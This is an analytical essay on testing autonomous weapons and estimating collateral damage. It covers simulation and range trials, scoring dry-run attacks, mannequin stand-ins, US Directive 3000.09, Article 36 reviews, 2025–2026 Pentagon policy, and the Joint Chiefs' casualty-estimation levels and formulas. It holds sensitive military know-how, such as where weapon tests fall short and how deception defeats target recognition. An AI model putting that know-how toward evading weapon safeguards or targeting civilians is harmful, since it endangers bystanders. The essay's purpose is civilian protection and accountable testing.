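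In a simulation, the software steers a virtual munition through a computer-generated landscape, and the view changes with every turn. Testers can make a school bus pull up beside a missile launcher two seconds before impact, then repeat the scene a thousand times with slightly different timing, without endangering anyone. This lets them find errors in recognizing objects, selecting targets and breaking off attacks. However, they will miss errors caused by conditions nobody programmed into the simulation, such as mud on a tractor when all the virtual tractors are clean.

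Engineers next test the real hardware in the laboratory, a method called hardware-in-the-loop testing. They mount the seeker on a table that tilts and turns as if in flight, project an infrared scene into its lens, and use another computer to calculate where the munition would go. This method is good at exposing timing faults. Suppose the software needs 0.1 seconds to examine an image on the developer's workstation but 1.5 seconds on the munition's small, hot processor. At 50 metres a second, the munition travels 75 metres between images, and a cyclist may ride into its path undetected. Engineers can also delay the operator's stop order to see what happens. But the projected scene is usually cruder than a real one, so the laboratory gives only a rough idea of how often the seeker will confuse a bus with a troop carrier.

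A live range adds real weather, dust and vibration, and perhaps effects that no programmer anticipated, such as glare off a wet roof. But a range is only one place, often a desert, and has only a few dozen vehicles. Testers keep the public out for safety, which removes most of the traffic and bystanders that the weapon might wrongly attack.

In an operational trial, soldiers with ordinary training plan and run the missions. American law bars the manufacturer's staff from taking part in the initial operational test of a major weapon, except in jobs they would also do in war. These trials expose mistakes made before the software receives any data, such as a tired lieutenant drawing the search area a kilometre too wide. They also show whether an operator who has watched 19 correct attacks still checks the twentieth. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate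 and colleagues, 2018), from a research institute that works for the Pentagon, calls for experiments with real operators to begin much earlier. The paper argues that the division of work between person and machine is part of the design, and that designers have no theory to guide it. Even a good operational trial does not reproduce the fear of being killed, and it rarely includes enough flights to catch an error that occurs once in 200.

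### Scoring an attack that never happens

In many range trials, nobody fires a weapon. An aircraft carries the seeker over the range, or the munition flies without a warhead, and the software searches as it would in war. The software records when it would have committed to an attack, and a safety system or pilot then keeps the aircraft away from the target. Scorers look up what was at the aim point and compare it with the commander's written order.

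Testers need a record of the ground truth that doesn't come from the weapon. They put satellite trackers on the vehicles, film the range from a second aircraft and set every clock to the same time. If the clocks on a munition and a lorry differ by two seconds, and the lorry is moving at 54 kilometres an hour, it will appear 30 metres from where it really was. Scorers may then record an attack on the lorry as an attack on the tank behind it. Observers also have to log anything that strays onto the range without a tracker.

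The table shows an invented flight. The order was to attack tanks of one model between 10:00 and 10:40.

| Time | What the software decided | What was there | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:06 | Not to attack | A tractor | Correct |
| 10:11 | To attack | A tractor with its loader raised | Wrong |
| 10:19 | To attack | A tank of the right model | Correct |
| 10:27 | To attack | A tank and an ambulance six metres apart, with the aim point known only to within ten metres | Undecided |
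| 10:43 | To attack | A tank of the right model | Wrong, because the time had run out |

In war, this munition would have hit the tractor at 10:11 and been destroyed, so the flight counts as one launch that ended in an attack on a non-target. Testers can still use the later decisions to judge how well the software recognizes targets and keeps to the time limit, but those decisions don't belong in the error rate per launch.

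Scorers should decide before the trial how to count cases that nobody can settle. If 100 decisions to attack include two wrong ones and five unsettled ones, the error rate is between 2% and 7%. A report that leaves out the five cases without saying so will give a rate of about 2.1%. A dry run leaves out the final dive, the fuse and the fragments, so testers need separate firings at empty vehicles to find out where the warhead lands and how far the damage spreads.

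An engineer who knows only that the software chose wrongly at 10:11 cannot tell what to repair. Sparrow and colleagues divide a machine's decision into perceiving objects, reasoning about them and selecting an action, and argue that testers must record what happens inside the system at each step. They cite an Uber test car that killed a woman crossing a road at night in 2018. From the outside, observers could see only that the car failed to brake in time. American investigators later used its logs to show that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. A better camera would not have fixed the problem, because the software kept changing its classification of her, discarded her earlier movements each time, and had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. A safety driver was also in the car but did not intervene in time.

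### Stand-ins for civilians and friendly forces

Testers cannot put civilians in front of an armed munition, so they use mannequins, sometimes heated, or empty cars towed on cables. A mannequin stands still and is equally warm all over, so it does not reproduce the uneven heat of a human body or the way civilians turn around, carry shopping, run when they hear an engine, and pull children along by the hand.

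Actors move more naturally, and testers can use them safely if the aircraft carries only a sensor and stays at a safe height. But actors know that nothing will hit them, so they may walk calmly when real villagers would run. They also follow a script that reflects its writer's assumptions about what civilians look like. Soldiers often play the villagers because they are available, so the simulated population consists of fit young adults.

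It is also hard to test realistically whether a system can tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones. The test team can easily borrow its own army's tanks but may have few or no real enemy ones, so it disguises other vehicles with plywood and sheet metal. The software may then tell friend from enemy by the plywood. Friendly vehicles on a range also tend to have working radio transponders and stay in their assigned area, whereas fratricide is more likely when the transponder has failed and the crew is lost.

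A test that uses mannequins in place of civilians understates the danger to civilians if the software rejects mannequins as targets more easily than it rejects real people. It overstates the danger if the mannequins look more like soldiers than most civilians do. Testers can check for either bias by filming mannequins and volunteers with the same unarmed sensor and comparing the target scores the software gives them. If the mannequins average 0.1 and the volunteers 0.4, a trial that used only mannequins is poor evidence that the weapon will spare people.

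### Conditions that the test left out

In December 2021, Daniel Simpson, an American general, described how badly a change of viewpoint had affected an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program. According to Defense One, developers had trained the program on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then tested it on data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was 90% confident. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm. His remark did not include the number of images tested or how many of the mistakes were false alarms, so the 25 percent figure can't be turned into a rate of attacks on non-targets.

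Later results show that the problem persisted after that program. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven, the Pentagon's main system for finding objects in imagery, recognised tanks correctly about 60% of the time, while soldiers did so 84% of the time. Maven's score fell below 30% in snow. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues also found that accuracy varied widely between videos of combat in Ukraine. These tests covered recognition software rather than complete weapons, for which militaries seldom publish results, but they show that a good score in one place is a poor guide to performance in another.

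Testers cannot try every combination of conditions. If ten factors, such as weather, viewing angle and type of camouflage, each have five settings, there are almost 9.8 million combinations. Flying each one once would take more than 1,300 years at 20 flights a day. Sparrow and colleagues argue that testers cannot solve this problem by sampling combinations at random, as pollsters do with voters, because nobody knows how often each combination will occur in a war.

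A small calculation shows why that matters. Suppose a munition wrongly attacks 0.2% of the non-targets it meets in open country and 4% of those it meets in villages. If testers expect 5% of the encounters to take place in villages, the overall rate is

0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.39%

If the front moves and the share rises to 40%, the rate becomes

0.60 × 0.2% + 0.40 × 4% = 1.72%

The munition now makes more than four times as many errors per non-target, even though it has not changed and both of the testers' measurements were accurate. Testers should therefore report the two rates separately, so that commanders can calculate the total for the place where they will fight.

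Sparrow and colleagues recommend searching for the combinations of conditions in which the system fails, rather than sampling them, and then building an argument for its safety from all the available evidence. They cite the practice for explosives, where analysts accept risks of less than one in a million even though no test could confirm a figure that low. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because engineers understand detonators far better than they do trained neural networks. The researchers exempt systems that apply a simple threshold to a few sensor readings, since testers can cover these by ordinary methods. A commander can also reduce the number of conditions that matter by confining a weapon to a small area for a short time, though this doesn't make the software simpler.

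### Opponents and other systems

An enemy will look for conditions that the test left out. Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes how eight US Marines tried to approach an experimental robot after its developers had spent days training it to detect them. Two somersaulted across the ground, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The robot detected none of them. Its software only missed people, but deception can also cause a weapon to attack the wrong people. For instance, if an army moves its soldiers in civilian buses, the other side might broaden its target profile to include buses.

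A test needs opponents who are free to invent tricks of their own. If the developer writes the enemy's script, the enemy will probably use countermeasures the developer has already defeated. It's better to give the enemy's role to a separate team, tell the team how the weapon works, and reward it whenever the weapon attacks the wrong thing.

Other military equipment on the same side can also cause errors. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, and that the radars and command posts could not combine their tracks into a reliable common picture. A trial of one battery on an uncluttered range would not have reproduced the failure to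 combine tracks. Training exercises had repeatedly exposed the identification fault before the war, but nobody had fixed it.

### Checking the simulator

Simulation lets testers try far more combinations of conditions than they could in real flights, but they then have to show that its results match reality. Suppose 100,000 simulated flights end in ten attacks on non-targets, a rate of 0.01%, and 300 real flights end in none. The real flights are far too few to confirm the simulated rate, because a munition with a true error rate of 0.5%, fifty times the simulated one, would still have a 22% chance of completing 300 flights without an error.

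Testers learn more by comparing simulated and real flights on measurements that every flight produces, such as the distance at which the software first detects a vehicle or the confidence score it gives a tractor. Suppose the munition attacks anything that scores above 0.8. If simulated tractors average 0.2 and real ones average 0.6, the simulated error rate is probably too low, even though no real tractor has yet crossed the threshold.

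A simulator that matches real flights in one setting may not match them in another. For example, it may reproduce a summer desert well but draw snow badly. If the developers trained the recognition software on images from the same simulator, the software may have learned how that simulator draws a tank, and so do better in virtual tests than outdoors.

### What an update does to earlier results

Armies in a fast-moving war want to change a weapon's software as soon as the enemy changes camouflage. Each change makes the earlier trials less relevant, just as retraining after an error does. Testers rarely have time to repeat every trial, so they first run the old and new versions on the same recordings.

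After a software update, testers need to compare the old and new versions object by object on the same recordings. Suppose the old version wrongly flagged 40 of 10,000 civilian vehicles as targets and the new one flags 30. The update may have corrected 25 old mistakes and introduced 15 new ones. If all 15 are among the 50 ambulances in the set, the new version wrongly flags 30% of the ambulances. The developers also shouldn't see the recordings, or they may adjust the software until it passes on those vehicles.

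Test evidence includes records of which version underwent which test. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance that took effect in September 2026 for software that programmers write with AI assistance. Teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test the software, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. The guidance covers military software in general, and checking a recognition program's code does not replace testing what the program recognises.

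### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires testing for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever purchasing procedure a programme uses. The department wants evidence that the weapons work in realistic surroundings "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Developers must check that the hardware and software meet their specifications and suit their purpose, and testers must look for unanticipated behaviour. The directive doesn't specify a minimum number of trials or which civilian objects a test must include.

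After the initial operational test, the weapon's owners must keep collecting data and test any further change to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. The directive emphasizes changes to operating states, such as searching, attacking or returning to base. If an update creates a new state, the Pentagon's director of operational testing can order extra tests of that state. If an update alters which state can follow which, the whole weapon may need another operational test, for example when a drone that used to return home after losing its radio link now starts searching for targets.

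Retraining a recognition program may change what the weapon attacks without changing any of those states or transitions. The general duty to test changes covers this, as does a duty to monitor whether a new design or new surroundings call for more testing "to avoid unintended engagements". But officials must decide how much testing is appropriate, and they could easily treat a retrained program as a minor update.

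In the senior review before fielding, officials check the test results, the operators' training, and whether someone will watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. A modified weapon has to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, targets, missions, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. The directive doesn't say how large a difference counts as substantial.

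Purely semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews, as are the supervised defensive weapons mentioned earlier and autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers. All of these must still be tested. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior reviews, but as the directive is worded, the waiver does not cover the separate section on testing. A text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, would require the defence secretary to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and explain the reasons.

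Outsiders have few ways to check how strictly officials apply these requirements. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the senior reviews, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the process for any particular weapon.

### Legal reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't bound by the article but reviews its weapons under its own rules. For weapons that need senior approval, the directive requires a preliminary legal review before development and a complete one before fielding.

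A lawyer reviewing an ordinary bomb can ask how far from the aim point it usually lands. With an autonomous weapon, he also has to know what it will aim at, because the law bans weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. He therefore needs the testers' error rates for each kind of place where the force intends to use it. If a munition wrongly attacks 0.1% of non-targets in open desert and 9% in towns, he might approve it for the desert alone, but he couldn't make that distinction from an average of the two rates. The law sets no error rate above which a weapon becomes indiscriminate, so he has to use his judgement even when the data is good.

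A lawyer reviewing a weapon can approve only what the testers examined. Article 36 does not specify when an updated weapon counts as new, whereas the American directive expressly requires reviews of modifications. States don't have to publish their reviews, and no international body inspects them, so if a state's lawyers accept the manufacturer's figures without asking what was on the test range, other states are unlikely to find out.

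### American policy in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. He said that an internal review had found redundant work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Testing continued because the armed services carry out most tests themselves. But Congress created the office in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the services that want them, and Directive 3000.09 makes it responsible for standards of realistic testing and for approving the test plans of major programmes. With half the staff, it can presumably question fewer of those plans in detail.

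The White House memorandum of June 2026 gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing military and intelligence AI. It also asked for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety tests. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it.

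On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems. It applies to systems with and without autonomy and leaves Directive 3000.09 in place. ExecutiveGov lists its main provisions:

- Officials must use existing approvals and test results from other parts of the government when commanders face the same threat.
- The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
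- Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information.
- Officials must give interim or conditional approval if tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable.

Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, adds that a joint task force will store technical data and hazard assessments for all the services. Sharing this information could improve testing as well as shorten it. For example, if the Army has already found that a gun's radar confuses geese with drones, the Navy should not have to rediscover it.

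The phrase "the same threat" is risky because two bases may face the same model of drone but have very different things flying past them. If a gun makes no errors at a desert base, that is little evidence of how it would perform at an airfield with police helicopters and light aircraft overhead. The rule on safety reviews is narrower, since it refers to the same system and use, and officials could read "use" to include the surroundings. They would be wise to consider the surroundings when applying test results too.

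The ten-day limit has a similar weakness, because a lawyer can read a test report in ten days but can't order a new range trial and wait for the results. Much therefore depends on whether he may declare the information incomplete, which would keep the ten days from starting. The memorandum also makes it more work to refuse a request, since anyone who does so must sign an explanation. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a corrected version of 5 November tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". The policy does not, however, tell commanders to ignore the risk of acting. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces the official announcement, which says the memorandum doesn't authorise "compromises to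 public or Service member safety".

Two days after signing it, Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, which is meant to create a new Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) describes plans for a purchasing process that brings soldiers and manufacturers together and emphasises rapid testing and fielding. In an October letter quoted by MeriTalk, the project's leaders wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity. The letter gave no date for starting operational testing. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that a 30 November memorandum kept the 2027 deadline.

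Competitions reveal attacks on non-targets only if the organisers include non-targets and score attacks on them. Suppose one munition attacks 18 of 20 enemy vehicles and 6 of 100 civilian ones, while a rival attacks 15 of the 20 and none of the 100. A contest that counts only attacks on enemy vehicles will pick the first. If the course has no civilian vehicles, the organisers won't learn that the two munitions differ in how often they attack them. Combat provides real civilians and a real enemy, but much worse ground truth than a test range, because nobody has put trackers on the vehicles. Errors found in combat also harm the people the weapon wrongly attacks.

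### The argument over speed

The case for faster approval is strongest when an attack could come at any time. A thorough test doesn't help a base without a working defence if the drones arrive before the test ends. Long tests can also go out of date, because an enemy who changes his drones every few weeks will be using different ones by the time the final report is finished. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology may be outdated within six months and that the United States has to be able to respond to its adversaries' new capabilities. Early use in exercises can also reveal problems that developers would not find on their own test range.

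Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that he worried about the Pentagon moving "so fast" that it would not think through the consequences. When testing is rushed, the tests most likely to be dropped are those with rare conditions and unusual bystanders, which are slow to arrange and usually reveal no errors. Skipping them makes little difference on most days, but when it does matter, many copies of the weapon may fail together, and the victims may be people who had no say in the decision and gained nothing from the time saved.

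Treating delay as a risk is reasonable, but it makes good test data more valuable. Suppose that leaving an airfield undefended for three more months would lead to two deaths on average, and that a new counter-drone missile might have a fault that makes it shoot down an airliner with 150 people aboard. If the chance of that happening in those three months is 1%, fielding the missile now would cause 1.5 deaths on average, fewer than waiting. If the chance is 2%, it would cause three. The right decision depends on which estimate is correct, which only further testing could establish, and an official who has to explain every delay may be reluctant to ask for more tests.

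The commander may have a better option than either choice: he could field the missile at once but permit it to fire only when the airspace is closed to airliners. The rest of the time, its software would track airliners without firing. That would protect the airfield for part of the day while testers collected the missing data. An interim approval would suit this arrangement if it specified the place and hours, required testers to collect the data, and expired unless someone examined the data.

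## Estimating collateral damage before an attack

A commander who accepts some risk to bystanders, as in the airfield example, needs an estimate of how many people an attack might harm. Militaries already make such estimates for bombs and shells, and most public information about the methods is American. The American procedure starts with a target that someone has already identified at a known location. When a weapon searches for its own targets, nobody knows the specific target or its location in advance, so the estimate has to cover everything the weapon might attack, including by mistake.

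### Three terms for harm to bystanders

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to all American forces, defines collateral damage as "unintentional or incidental injury or damage" to people or objects that were not lawful military targets in the circumstances. Additional Protocol I, whose proportionality rule forbids excessive incidental harm, refers to "loss of civilian life, injury to civilians, damage to civilian objects". The American wording is wider in that it also covers harm to prisoners of war and badly wounded enemy soldiers, who aren't civilians but aren't lawful targets either.

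"Civilian harm" is a broader term. In a 2023 instruction, the Pentagon defined it as civilian casualties and damage to civilian objects resulting from military operations, whatever mistake or accident caused them. The instruction also directs forces to consider, as far as practicable, damage to the services on which civilians depend. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, still uses the term in its report on operations in 2025, which describes efforts to "mitigate and respond to civilian harm" (Department of War, 2026).

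| What happens | Collateral damage (US) | Incidental harm (treaty wording) | Civilian harm (US) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A missile aimed at a depot kills a passing cyclist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It also kills a prisoner of war | Yes | No | No |
| It also wrecks an enemy lorry parked nearby | No, this is "additional damage" | No | No |
| An officer mistakes a house for a command post and kills the family inside | Unclear | No, because the house was the object of the attack | Yes |
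| People fall ill after an attack damages a water main | Unclear | Disputed | Yes, as far as practicable |

The word "unintentional" in the American definition of collateral damage seems to cover the deaths of the family in the house, because the officer did not intend to harm civilians. The Joint Chiefs apparently read it that way, since a footnote in their instruction attributes most collateral damage incidents to misidentified targets. But most people use "collateral damage" only for harm caused by an attack on something else. That narrower sense is more useful here because a smaller warhead can spare a target's neighbours but not a family whose house is the target.

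### The no-strike list and the five levels

The 2015 instruction is an old edition. According to Defense Daily, a trade publication, its replacement is classified, so some details may have changed.

Planners start with the no-strike list, a database of places that the force must not attack, such as hospitals, schools, embassies and places of worship. Intelligence staff record the location, outline and function of each. A place can lose its protection if, for example, the enemy uses it to store weapons, and a senior commander can then approve an attack. The rules also require analysts to map protected buildings on military bases separately and to assume that they still serve their protected function unless someone confirms otherwise. Such records should protect a school close to a naval base, like the one in Minab, but they work only if somebody has entered the school correctly.

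Before an attack, staff must answer five questions. Has somebody positively identified the target? Is there anything protected within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon or method spare it? If not, how many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure? Is that harm excessive, and does a more senior commander have to decide whether to attack?

To answer the second question, an analyst looks up the weapon's collateral effects radius, the distance within which the risk to bystanders is unacceptably high, and marks the area within that distance of the target. If that area contains nothing protected, the analyst rates the attack "low" and stops. Otherwise, the analyst moves to the next level, which uses more precise information and usually gives a smaller area, but leaves the crew less freedom in how to attack.

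| Level | What the analyst uses | Restriction if the rating is low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One radius that covers almost every non-nuclear weapon in the American inventory | None |
| 2 | A general radius for precision-guided weapons | A guided weapon |
| 3 | The radius for a particular weapon and fuse | That weapon and fuse |
| 4 | The strength of nearby buildings | Usually a warhead that explodes underground or inside the target |
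| 5 | The number of people likely to be nearby | Possibly a particular time of day |

Suppose a school stands 200 metres from an enemy radar. If the Level 1 radius is 300 metres, the rating is high. If the radius for a particular bomb at Level 3 is 150 metres, the rating is low, but the crew may use only that bomb and fuse. (These distances are invented, since the real tables are not public.)

People can still get hurt when the rating is low. In the first three levels, a low rating means that a person in summer clothing, standing in the open just outside the radius, has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors and sets the limit at less than 1% structural damage to their buildings.

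The radius includes an allowance for inaccuracy, because the weapon may miss its aim point and the target may not be exactly where the map shows it. The Joint Chiefs combine these two errors as

total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

where each error is the distance that covers 90% of cases. If the delivery error is 6 metres and the location error is 8 metres, the total is 10 metres.

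Planners can reduce the danger by setting the warhead to explode underground, attacking from a direction that sends most fragments away from a school, or moving the aim point. They can also take account of walls that shield bystanders. Some measures protect one group but endanger another. For example, a warhead that explodes in the air does less damage to buildings but throws more fragments at people outside.

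### The casualty estimate and who must approve it

An attack reaches Level 5 if these measures are not enough or if the target serves both military and civilian purposes, as a power station may. The analyst then makes a casualty estimate for each affected building or outdoor area:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is the share of people in a building whom the attack is likely to kill or injure. It is 0.25 for buildings that lie only in the outer half of the radius and 1 for all others. Local tables give population density by day, by night and during special events such as religious festivals.

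Suppose a three-storey block of flats has 18,000 square feet of floor space, and half of the block lies in the outer half of the radius. The affected area is 9,000 square feet. At night, with four people per 1,000 square feet, the estimate is 9 × 4 × 0.25 = 9 casualties. By day, with two people per 1,000 square feet, it is 4.5, which the analyst rounds up to 5.

He then compares these figures with the casualty cut-off value in the rules of engagement. If the cut-off is five, the attack is rated low, provided it happens by day. An attack can therefore be rated low even if the planners expect it to kill or injure five civilians. If the estimate exceeds the cut-off regardless of when the attack happens, the rating is high, and the defence secretary or the president must approve the attack unless they have delegated that power.

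The cut-off determines who makes the decision, not whether the attack is lawful. Two expected civilian casualties could be excessive for destroying a single lorry, while ten might not be for stopping a missile about to hit a city. The Pentagon reportedly removed the cut-off from its targeting doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that, without a cut-off or something like it, the military lacks a "forcing mechanism" for discussing how many civilian casualties are acceptable.

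The estimate doesn't bind a commander. The Joint Chiefs list it as one of several considerations, along with the mission and the risk to friendly forces, and don't want it to be the sole reason for delaying an attack on a lawful target. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), likewise presents its method as an aid to decisions rather than a restrictive framework.

### What the estimate leaves out

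The Joint Chiefs' method assumes that the weapon works as designed and that the crew delivers it as planned. It doesn't count people whose presence nobody can predict, such as drivers on a road, or harm from secondary explosions, such as when a missile sets off an ammunition depot. Its tables also assume rolling ground and soft soil. On flat, open ground, fragments can be dangerous at considerably greater distances.

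American forces don't have to make this kind of estimate for tank guns, machine guns and most guns and rockets fired directly from aircraft. The Joint Chiefs reason that the danger from these weapons comes from where the shots land, not from the explosion. Troops must still follow the law of war when using these weapons. Cyberattacks would need a separate method, which did not exist in 2015.

The accuracy of the estimates is also unclear. A 2018 study quoted in Defense Daily found that the Pentagon had never calibrated the process against real-world data. According to the study, recalibration could correct underestimates, but it could also free commanders to make attacks they had avoided out of mistaken concern about casualties. The Pentagon replies that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes.

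The most important omission for autonomous weapons is misidentification. To answer the first of the five questions, the analyst only has to confirm that somebody has identified the target. The analyst then does the rest of the calculation on the assumption that the identification is correct. If officers mistake a family's house for a command post used only by the enemy, the estimate includes the neighbours but leaves out the family, who are the most likely to die.

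### Why a searching weapon does not fit

The procedure stops if nobody has identified the target. A munition that searches a valley for tanks has no identified target at launch because its software identifies one later, perhaps half an hour into the flight. The analyst therefore has no aim point around which to draw a radius, and doesn't know which houses will be nearby or whether children will be walking home from school when the munition strikes.

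The person estimating the damage knows the outer limits that the commander has set for the search area, so he could treat the whole area as one target and draw the radius around its edge. The Joint Chiefs do something similar for a group of unguided bombs, but the area in their example is only tens of metres across. A search area of 20 square kilometres would probably contain houses, so the rating would almost always be high, even if the munition was very unlikely to attack anything near them.

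The instruction's approach to moving targets is more useful. For a target driving along a road, the analyst can draw the radius around each nearby building instead of around the target, and the crew can wait until the target is outside all the circles. A commander could load a map of such circles into a searching munition and rule out attacks inside them. With 400 houses and an invented radius of 30 metres, the circles would cover at most 1.1 square kilometres, or about 6% of the search area, so the munition could still attack targets in most of it.

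This protects people in mapped houses, provided that the munition can determine its position accurately and the enemy isn't jamming its navigation, but it doesn't protect a family on a tractor in an open field. If the software misidentifies the tractor as a tank, the munition will attack as soon as the tractor is outside the circles.

### Estimating harm over the whole area

An analyst can include such mistakes by calculating the expected harm over the whole search area. He divides the area into places, estimates the chance of an attack at each, and adds up the results:

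*E* = Σ (chance of an attack there × civilians exposed there)

Here "exposed" means close enough to be harmed, or inside the object the munition attacks. If the chances add up to 1, *E* is the average number of civilians exposed per attack.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose 50 civilians per square kilometre are spread evenly over the area, and the warhead endangers everyone within 10 metres. The danger zone covers π × 10² ≈ 314 square metres, or 0.000314 square kilometres, so an attack exposes an average of

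50 × 0.000314 ≈ 0.016 civilians

who happen to be near the object attacked. That is about one civilian in 64 attacks, which most commanders would probably consider a small risk.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks hit a civilian vehicle with three people in it, because the software takes it for a military one. This adds

0.05 × 3 = 0.15 civilians per attack

The total expected harm is about 0.166, and 91% of it comes from misidentification, so an estimate that assumed correct identification would have left out most of the harm.

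The result depends heavily on the inputs. Each row below changes one number and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Civilians exposed near the object attacked | Civilians exposed in misidentified objects | Share due to misidentification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.016 | 0.15 | 91% |
| 0.5% of attacks hit a civilian vehicle, not 5% | 0.016 | 0.015 | 49% |
| The wrongly attacked vehicle is a bus with 20 people | 0.016 | 1.0 | 98% |
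| Most wrongly attacked vehicles are empty, with 0.1 people on average | 0.016 | 0.005 | 24% |
| The harm radius is 50 metres, not 10 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 28% |
| The population density is 2,000 per square kilometre, not 50 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 19% |

Misidentification therefore causes most of the expected harm when warheads are small and the area is thinly populated, where a commander might feel safest using an autonomous weapon. With large warheads or in towns, most of the expected harm is to people near the object attacked, and the ordinary estimate includes more of it. At the original density, the two sources of harm are equal at a radius of about 31 metres.

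The 5% is the share of attacks that hit an occupied civilian vehicle, not the software's false-positive rate. An analyst would therefore have to update it as targets become rarer and use a separate figure for each kind of place.

Civilians and attacks are rarely spread evenly across an area. Suppose villages with 2,000 people per square kilometre occupy 2% of the area, and the other 98% has ten people per square kilometre. The average is still about 50. But if enemy vehicles hide in villages, so that 30% of attacks take place there, the average density around an attack is 0.3 × 2,000 + 0.7 × 10 = 607 per square kilometre. The harm near the object attacked then rises from 0.016 to about 0.19 civilians per attack. The analyst therefore has to use the density where attacks are likely rather than the average for the whole area.

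An average can also obscure the worst outcomes. Under the Joint Chiefs' rounding rule, 0.166 becomes one casualty, but in the original example one attack in 20 exposes three people at once. A commander should see the chance of such an attack as well as the average, and the expected total for the operation. If 20 munitions each make one attack, the expected number of civilians exposed is 3.3, which a commander who approves each launch separately could miss.

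### How much harm misidentification has caused

The best public evidence on the causes of civilian casualties comes from strikes that people planned and approved. *"Mistakes" in War* (2024), an article co-written by the journalist Azmat Khan, uses more than 1,300 American military assessments of alleged civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. Khan obtained them by suing the Pentagon. Reporters also inspected wreckage and interviewed survivors at some of the strike sites.

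| Cause | Share of cases in the Pentagon's records | Share of incidents at sites the reporters visited | Share of deaths and injuries at those sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misidentified target | 4% | 17% | Nearly a third |
| Failure to detect civilians | A fifth | 37% | Nearly three-quarters |

The last column adds up to more than 100%, so some strikes must have involved both errors. The figures from the military's records cover cases in which investigators thought civilians had more likely than not died or been injured. The reporters visited a limited number of sites, which may not be typical of the whole campaign.

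On these figures, misidentification caused a large share of the harm but not most of it. This is consistent with the worked example, because aircraft often dropped large bombs on towns, and the rows for a wide radius and a dense population give shares of 28% and 19%. But it shows that a commander shouldn't apply the 91% to other weapons and places. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the Joint Chiefs' footnote, which cites "operational feedback" but gives no figures. The footnote may be based on other wars or on a different way of counting causes.

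None of these percentages can replace the 5% in the example, because the formula needs the share of all attacks that hit the wrong target. The percentages show how often misidentification played a part in attacks that harmed civilians. Calculating the share for all attacks would also require a count of those that harmed no civilians.

Failure to detect civilians was the larger cause, and it can also make an estimate too low. An analyst who thinks a building is empty will enter zero civilians, however good the formula. The two errors can have the same origin. In September 2015, American aircraft bombed two family homes in Mosul, killing four civilians, after analysts saw up to seven men outside and somebody opening a gate for cars. The analysts took the gate as a sign of controlled access to an Islamic State headquarters. They saw no weapons but reasoned that the group tended to hide them.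 A later review found that more video might have revealed women and ordinary domestic activity.

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021), by the American research organisation CNA, classifies civilian harm more finely, into three types of collateral damage and two types of misidentification. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* identifies 12 pathways to harm in more than 2,000 incidents from 20 years of military operations. In the full version of the 2021 summary, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) observe that a precision-guided weapon does not protect civilians whom the attacker has mistaken for a military target, and may hit them more accurately.

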